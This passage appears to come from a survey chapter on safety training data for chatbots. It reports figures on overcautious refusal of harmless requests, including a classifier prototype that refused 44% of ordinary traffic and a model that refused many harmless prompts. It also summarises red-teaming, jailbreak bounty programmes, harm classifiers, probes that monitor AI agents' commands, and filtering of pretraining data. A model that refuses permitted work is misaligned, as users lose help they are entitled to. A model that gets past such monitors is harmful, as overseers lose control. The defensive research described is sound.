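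Some of the safety also came from damage to the models. After learning to copy refusals, gpt-oss-20b resisted every adapted disguise, but its score fell from 62.6% to 3.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 90.6% to 6.8% on a mathematics test. Han and colleagues also report that it refused many more harmless requests. On-policy training left gpt-oss-20b with 57.6% and 88.4% on the same two tests. It lowered Qwen3-8B's scores more, from 57.1% to 37.9% in science and from 80.8% to 59.2% in mathematics. The paper's title describes the degradation as minimal, which understates those losses.

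The same method reduced *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. The student received a multiple-choice question with a user's wrong suggestion attached, and the teacher received the question alone. Across three models, the share of answers that followed the wrong suggestion fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% after training on fixed answers. The method used 14,222 pairs of questions here, so a hundred may not be enough for every problem of this kind.

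On-policy consistency training works only if the teacher, a copy of the original model, already responds well to the plain request. If the original model would answer a dangerous question asked directly, the teacher will supply that answer as the correct response to every disguised version. Someone then has to recognise the request as dangerous and write a refusal for it, which is ordinary refusal training. A model trained only on disguised harmful requests may also refuse to help with a harmless story that resembles a disguise, because it has seen no examples of stories it should help to write. Developers could supply these examples by pairing a harmful and a harmless request in the same fictional setting.

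## Harm classifiers trained on red-team and synthetic data

Besides training a chatbot to refuse, developers can add a classifier, a second model that scores each request or reply for harm and blocks those above a threshold. Training the classifier takes many examples of harmful text, but ordinary conversations contain few. Developers therefore collect *red-team data*, which people or programs produce by trying to make a system fail. Like Gandhi and colleagues' drone crashes, these failures are deliberate and do little damage, since only the tester reads the harmful reply.

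### Paying people to make a chatbot misbehave

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude chatbots, built an early large collection of red-team data. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 US crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to say something harmful. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, deciding for themselves what "harmful" meant. This gave the chatbot two chances to fail, and each choice became a labelled comparison for a reward model that scores harmlessness.

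The workers attacked four kinds of model at three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The first was a plain language model, and the second was given a prompt with examples of good behaviour. The third generated 16 replies and kept the two that the reward model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with RLHF against the reward model. The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while size made no clear difference to the others. Choosing from 16 replies was the strongest defence at every size, though these models tended to avoid harm by giving evasive replies.

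The prompted models were not significantly harder to attack than the plain ones, even though such prompts had been effective in Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed questions. People looking for failures had found weaknesses that the fixed questions did not reveal.

The reward model was trained only on attacks against the largest prompted model, which received 17,739 of the attempts. Its training data contained no comparisons of replies by the RLHF models, so it may have been less accurate on those replies, as the reward models in the overoptimisation experiments were.

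### A classifier for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on such attacks makes a classifier more reliable. Their system added a sentence to a short story, and they counted any addition in which a character got hurt as a catastrophe. A language model proposed the sentences, and a small classifier rejected those it scored as injurious. They trained the first classifier on 166,210 story extracts, about 10% of them injurious, then collected new examples through three rounds of attacks.

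1. Contractors wrote 1,492 extracts by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would score below 5%.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased the extracts, which produced 12,514 more.
3. Contractors wrote another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

People then labelled every extract, and many turned out to be harmless. The researchers removed an ordinary extract for each one they added, so all the classifiers trained on the same amount of data.

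| Measure | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a contractor to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless extracts rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Because the amount of data stayed constant, the longer search times are good evidence that the first classifier lacked the right examples. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so training doesn't seem to have replaced old weaknesses with new ones. But a contractor with the tool could still beat the final classifier in under half an hour.

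The ordinary test showed none of this improvement. Two misses in 2,447 are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, and ordinary stories contain few of the odd descriptions that the contractors invented.

Much of the reliability came from a very strict threshold. The classifier rejected any sentence with an injury score above about 0.2%, including a quarter of the harmless ones. This hardly harmed the stories, because the language model could write another sentence. A chatbot that refused a quarter of its users' harmless questions would be far less useful.

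### Examples written from a list of rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's attempt to achieve high reliability while wrongly refusing fewer requests. In preliminary experiments, they trained a chatbot on successful attacks, but what it learned did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from text to code. They then turned to classifiers, for which they generated most of the training data.

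1. People write a list of rules, which the company calls a constitution. It names harmful kinds of content, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless kinds, such as explanations of high-school chemistry.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies of each kind.
3. Other programs vary these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known styles of jailbreak.
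4. One classifier learns to score requests. Another scores the reply as the chatbot writes it, so the system can stop partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, though nine contained answers to more than six at that level. The most successful tester got answers to six questions in the same detail as an unguarded model, counting all their reports together. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

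A later version, limited to chemical weapons, used smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless topics. In an automated test, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds that its training data did not include, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation. Participants in the bounty programme spent thousands of hours attacking the earlier version, not this one, so the paper doesn't show a single system that both withstood those attacks and kept refusals and computation this low.

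The 0.38 points is an average, and false alarms were more common on chemistry questions. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of real users' chemistry questions. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26% of those in a harder, graduate-level test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so a lack of capacity explains some of them.

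Training on examples of harmless topics also helped the classifiers catch harmful requests. Adding the examples written from the harmless rules improved protection by over 40%, even though the data already included a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. The examples help because developers set the threshold by how many false alarms they can accept. Suppose that questions about household chemicals make up 1% of traffic, the classifier scores them all at 0.7, and the developer will tolerate false alarms on 0.5% of traffic. The threshold has to be above 0.7, and every harmful request that scores lower gets through. If training on harmless examples lowers the scores of those questions to 0.2, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.4 and catch more of the harmful requests.

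This is another case for boundary sampling, like the matched political requests that reduced wrongful refusals. But boundary sampling works only if the labels near the boundary are right. For the later version, Sharma and colleagues left out examples from automated red-teaming because many of the supposedly harmless requests were so close to the forbidden topics that they made the labels unreliable.

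### Reading the request and reply together

By January 2026, Anthropic had found weaknesses in classifiers that judge requests and replies separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with one that reads the reply together with the request. This used about 50% more compute, so they added a classifier that needs less compute to screen conversations first and pass on only the suspicious ones.

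In the final system, the first stage is a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the chatbot's own internal activations at each token. It costs almost nothing because the chatbot has already computed the activations. Training it is awkward, because each label applies to a whole conversation. Suppose two conversations share the same harmless opening and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for the opening towards 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at token t by

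wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σ exp(zₛ / τ),

where zₜ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ is set to 1. If the score is −4 in the opening and 3 in the harmful passage, the passage counts about 1,100 times as much per token. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless conversation, a confident alarm anywhere gets a large weight and a large penalty.

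The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Although all the models learned from the same kind of data, the errors of the probe and the larger classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. This may be why combining the scores worked so well. The ensembles in robot safety filters had less of this variety.

The table gives results for the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

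| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The paper's claim of a 40-fold saving compares the last system with the second. Compared with the first, the saving is about 29-fold.

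The savings are large and clear, but the ranking by safety is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and found one vulnerability. If it were as easy to break as the first, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. However, the questions and payments changed between tests, which may explain some of the difference.

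### What testers think of and what they find

No one in the bounty programme found a single attack that got the probe-free two-stage system to answer all eight questions in detail. Experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The testers' 569,000 queries were therefore a poor guide to what more skilled attackers could do.

Red-team data has its own selection effect, because it includes only attacks that somebody thought of. In Ganguli and colleagues' collection, about 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, an average of more than 600 each, and the researchers did not know what expertise these people had. The instructions told workers to avoid obvious profanity and encouraged them to choose subjects within their own tolerance for upsetting material, so the data probably has too few examples of the crudest abuse and the most disturbing subjects.

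An attack also enters the data as a failure only if it succeeds. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors could submit an extract only if the current classifier scored it below 5%, so the collection reflects the weaknesses of the classifiers in use at the time. Against the stronger classifiers, the contractors tended to find borderline injuries, while researchers on the team, who used the same tool but searched differently, found more obvious ones. The contractors' examples alone would have made the remaining failures look milder than they were.

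Payment also affects the search. Sharma and colleagues paid testers for each answer with half the detail of an unguarded model's, so testers had little reason to look for a more damaging method once they reached that level. The choice of questions also mattered, since only four reports got an answer this detailed to the hardest question, compared with over 30 for the easiest.

As a classifier improves, red-teamers find fewer new failures with the same effort. After Ziegler and colleagues' three rounds of adversarial training, finding each failure took about twice as long. Failures also become harder to find in reinforcement learning agents as the agents become safer.

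Writing examples from rules avoids this shortage, because a model can generate a thousand harmful requests whether or not they would get past the current classifier. But the examples depend on what the rule writers thought of. Developers don't need an example of every attack, though. Ziegler and colleagues' first two rounds made the third kind of attack harder, and Sharma and colleagues' classifiers blocked most attempts of unfamiliar kinds. These tests measure generalisation to attacks that the researchers could think of, which are probably easier to block than the ones they couldn't.

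### Training sets with almost no bad cases

Sometimes nobody can label the bad cases reliably. For example, the commands an AI agent runs on a company's computers might be too complex for people to check, and nearly all of the recorded commands would be safe. *Unsupervised elicitation* is meant to draw on what a language model has already learned about such cases, without human labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether it still works when the unlabelled data are mostly safe.

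One method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), asks whether a sequence of commands is suspicious, then gives the model two versions of the text, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". It records the model's activations for each, φ⁺ and φ⁻, and subtracts the average over the training set:

φ̂⁺ = φ⁺ − μ⁺ and φ̂⁻ = φ⁻ − μ⁻.

The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of the words "Yes" and "No". CCS then looks for a direction in the activations along which the two versions get confident and opposite scores, in the hope that it separates true answers from false ones. But if every sequence is safe, every "Yes" is false, so the average μ⁺ contains whatever marks an answer as false. Subtracting μ⁺ should therefore remove the signal CCS needs to tell true answers from false ones.

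Canavan and colleagues used training sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the command sequences were safe, then measured how well each method distinguished safe sequences from malicious ones, using a ranking score where 0.5 is chance. With the balanced set, CCS scored 0.75 on an 8-billion-parameter model. With 99% or 100% safe data, no method that learned from the set scored above 0.75, even on a 70-billion-parameter model, and most generalised poorly to malicious commands.

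The exception was a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The imbalance in the command data could not affect it because it never used that data. It scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, 0.08 below CCS's score there with balanced data. Labels from an unrelated subject can evidently make up for missing bad cases, but only if the model represents truth in a similar way across subjects.

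A score of 0.75 is too low for finding rare attacks, because on average a malicious sequence would look less suspicious than a quarter of the safe ones. In a log with 100,000 safe sequences, a reviewer who started with the most suspicious sequences would have to read about 25,000 safe ones to reach a typical attack.

The same study found an exception to the argument about averages. On school mathematics problems, training only on correct solutions made CCS much worse, as expected, but training only on wrong solutions worked about as well as training on a balanced set, or better. The subtraction should have removed the signal in both cases. Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain it. A one-sided training set therefore does not always reduce accuracy, but careful operation tends to produce sets with only good examples, the kind that reduced it here.

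A developer would have trouble noticing the failure, because measuring the ranking score requires labels and these methods are most useful where none exist. Canavan and colleagues suggest rebalancing the data with rough labels from a weaker classifier, but did not test this.

### Removing harmful text before training

Most of a language model's information about malicious commands, insults or weapons comes from *pretraining*, the first stage of training, which uses an enormous collection of text. Some developers filter harmful text out of this collection, deliberately creating a gap in the data and hoping that the model will then be unable to produce such text.

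Filtering can also make a model worse at recognising harm. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered text. Removing toxic documents made models write less toxic text but also made them worse at identifying it, even after further training on labelled toxic and harmless examples.

The strictest filter removed 39% of the documents and lowered average scores on question-answering tests by 2.7%. Training on less text could explain part of that loss, but it can't explain the results for identifying toxicity, because the models that did best at that task were trained on data from an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

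Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that some toxic text also makes a model easier to correct later. Their explanation is that a model represents concepts as directions in its activations. With more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. They measure the *entanglement* of concept i by

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. In a toy model, a concept that was rare in the data had high entanglement, which fell as examples of it became more common. If toxicity shares a direction with something useful, suppressing one will damage the other.

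To test this on real text, they trained models with 1 billion parameters on a mix of cleaned web pages and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including *steering*, which shifts the activations away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table gives average toxicity on one set of test prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

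| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful replies | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model with toxic data was better than the other model after every correction, although it started out worse. Weak steering is the fairest comparison because it left the two models almost equally good at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering did more damage to the model with toxic data, which may account for some of its very low score. Steering worked less well when more than 10% of the data was 4chan text.

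Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models with 4chan data also trained on more text overall. No comparison model was trained on the same amount of extra harmless text instead, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from toxicity and how much from variety. The evidence on jailbreaks is even weaker. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests for the model trained with toxic data and 46% for the model trained without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

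O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Ignorance* for filtering pretraining data. They focused on models that anyone can download and retrain, because users can remove a separate classifier and undo refusal training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter deleted every document flagged by a keyword list, about 8.4% of the pretraining data. A less strict filter used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

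The filtered models did badly on biology questions chosen as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of threat-related text over up to 10,000 steps, whereas people can usually undo other safeguards within a few hundred. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for example by a search tool.

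The results differ partly because the filters removed different things. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words, and Li and colleagues' model still produced plenty of toxic text after training only on clean pages. A model can't so easily work out the details of a laboratory method it has never read. Filtering therefore seems more promising for harms that depend on specialised facts than for those that depend on tone or intent.

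The three studies also measured different abilities. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that lacked certain knowledge, while Longpre and colleagues tested whether a model could recognise harmful text. A developer who wants both could filter the chatbot's training data and train the classifier from an unfiltered model. Anthropic's method requires an unfiltered model anyway, because a model has to know about a danger to write realistic examples of it. The 2026 probe would be harder to combine with filtering, since it uses the chatbot's activations, and a chatbot that has never read about a danger may not represent it clearly enough for a probe to detect.
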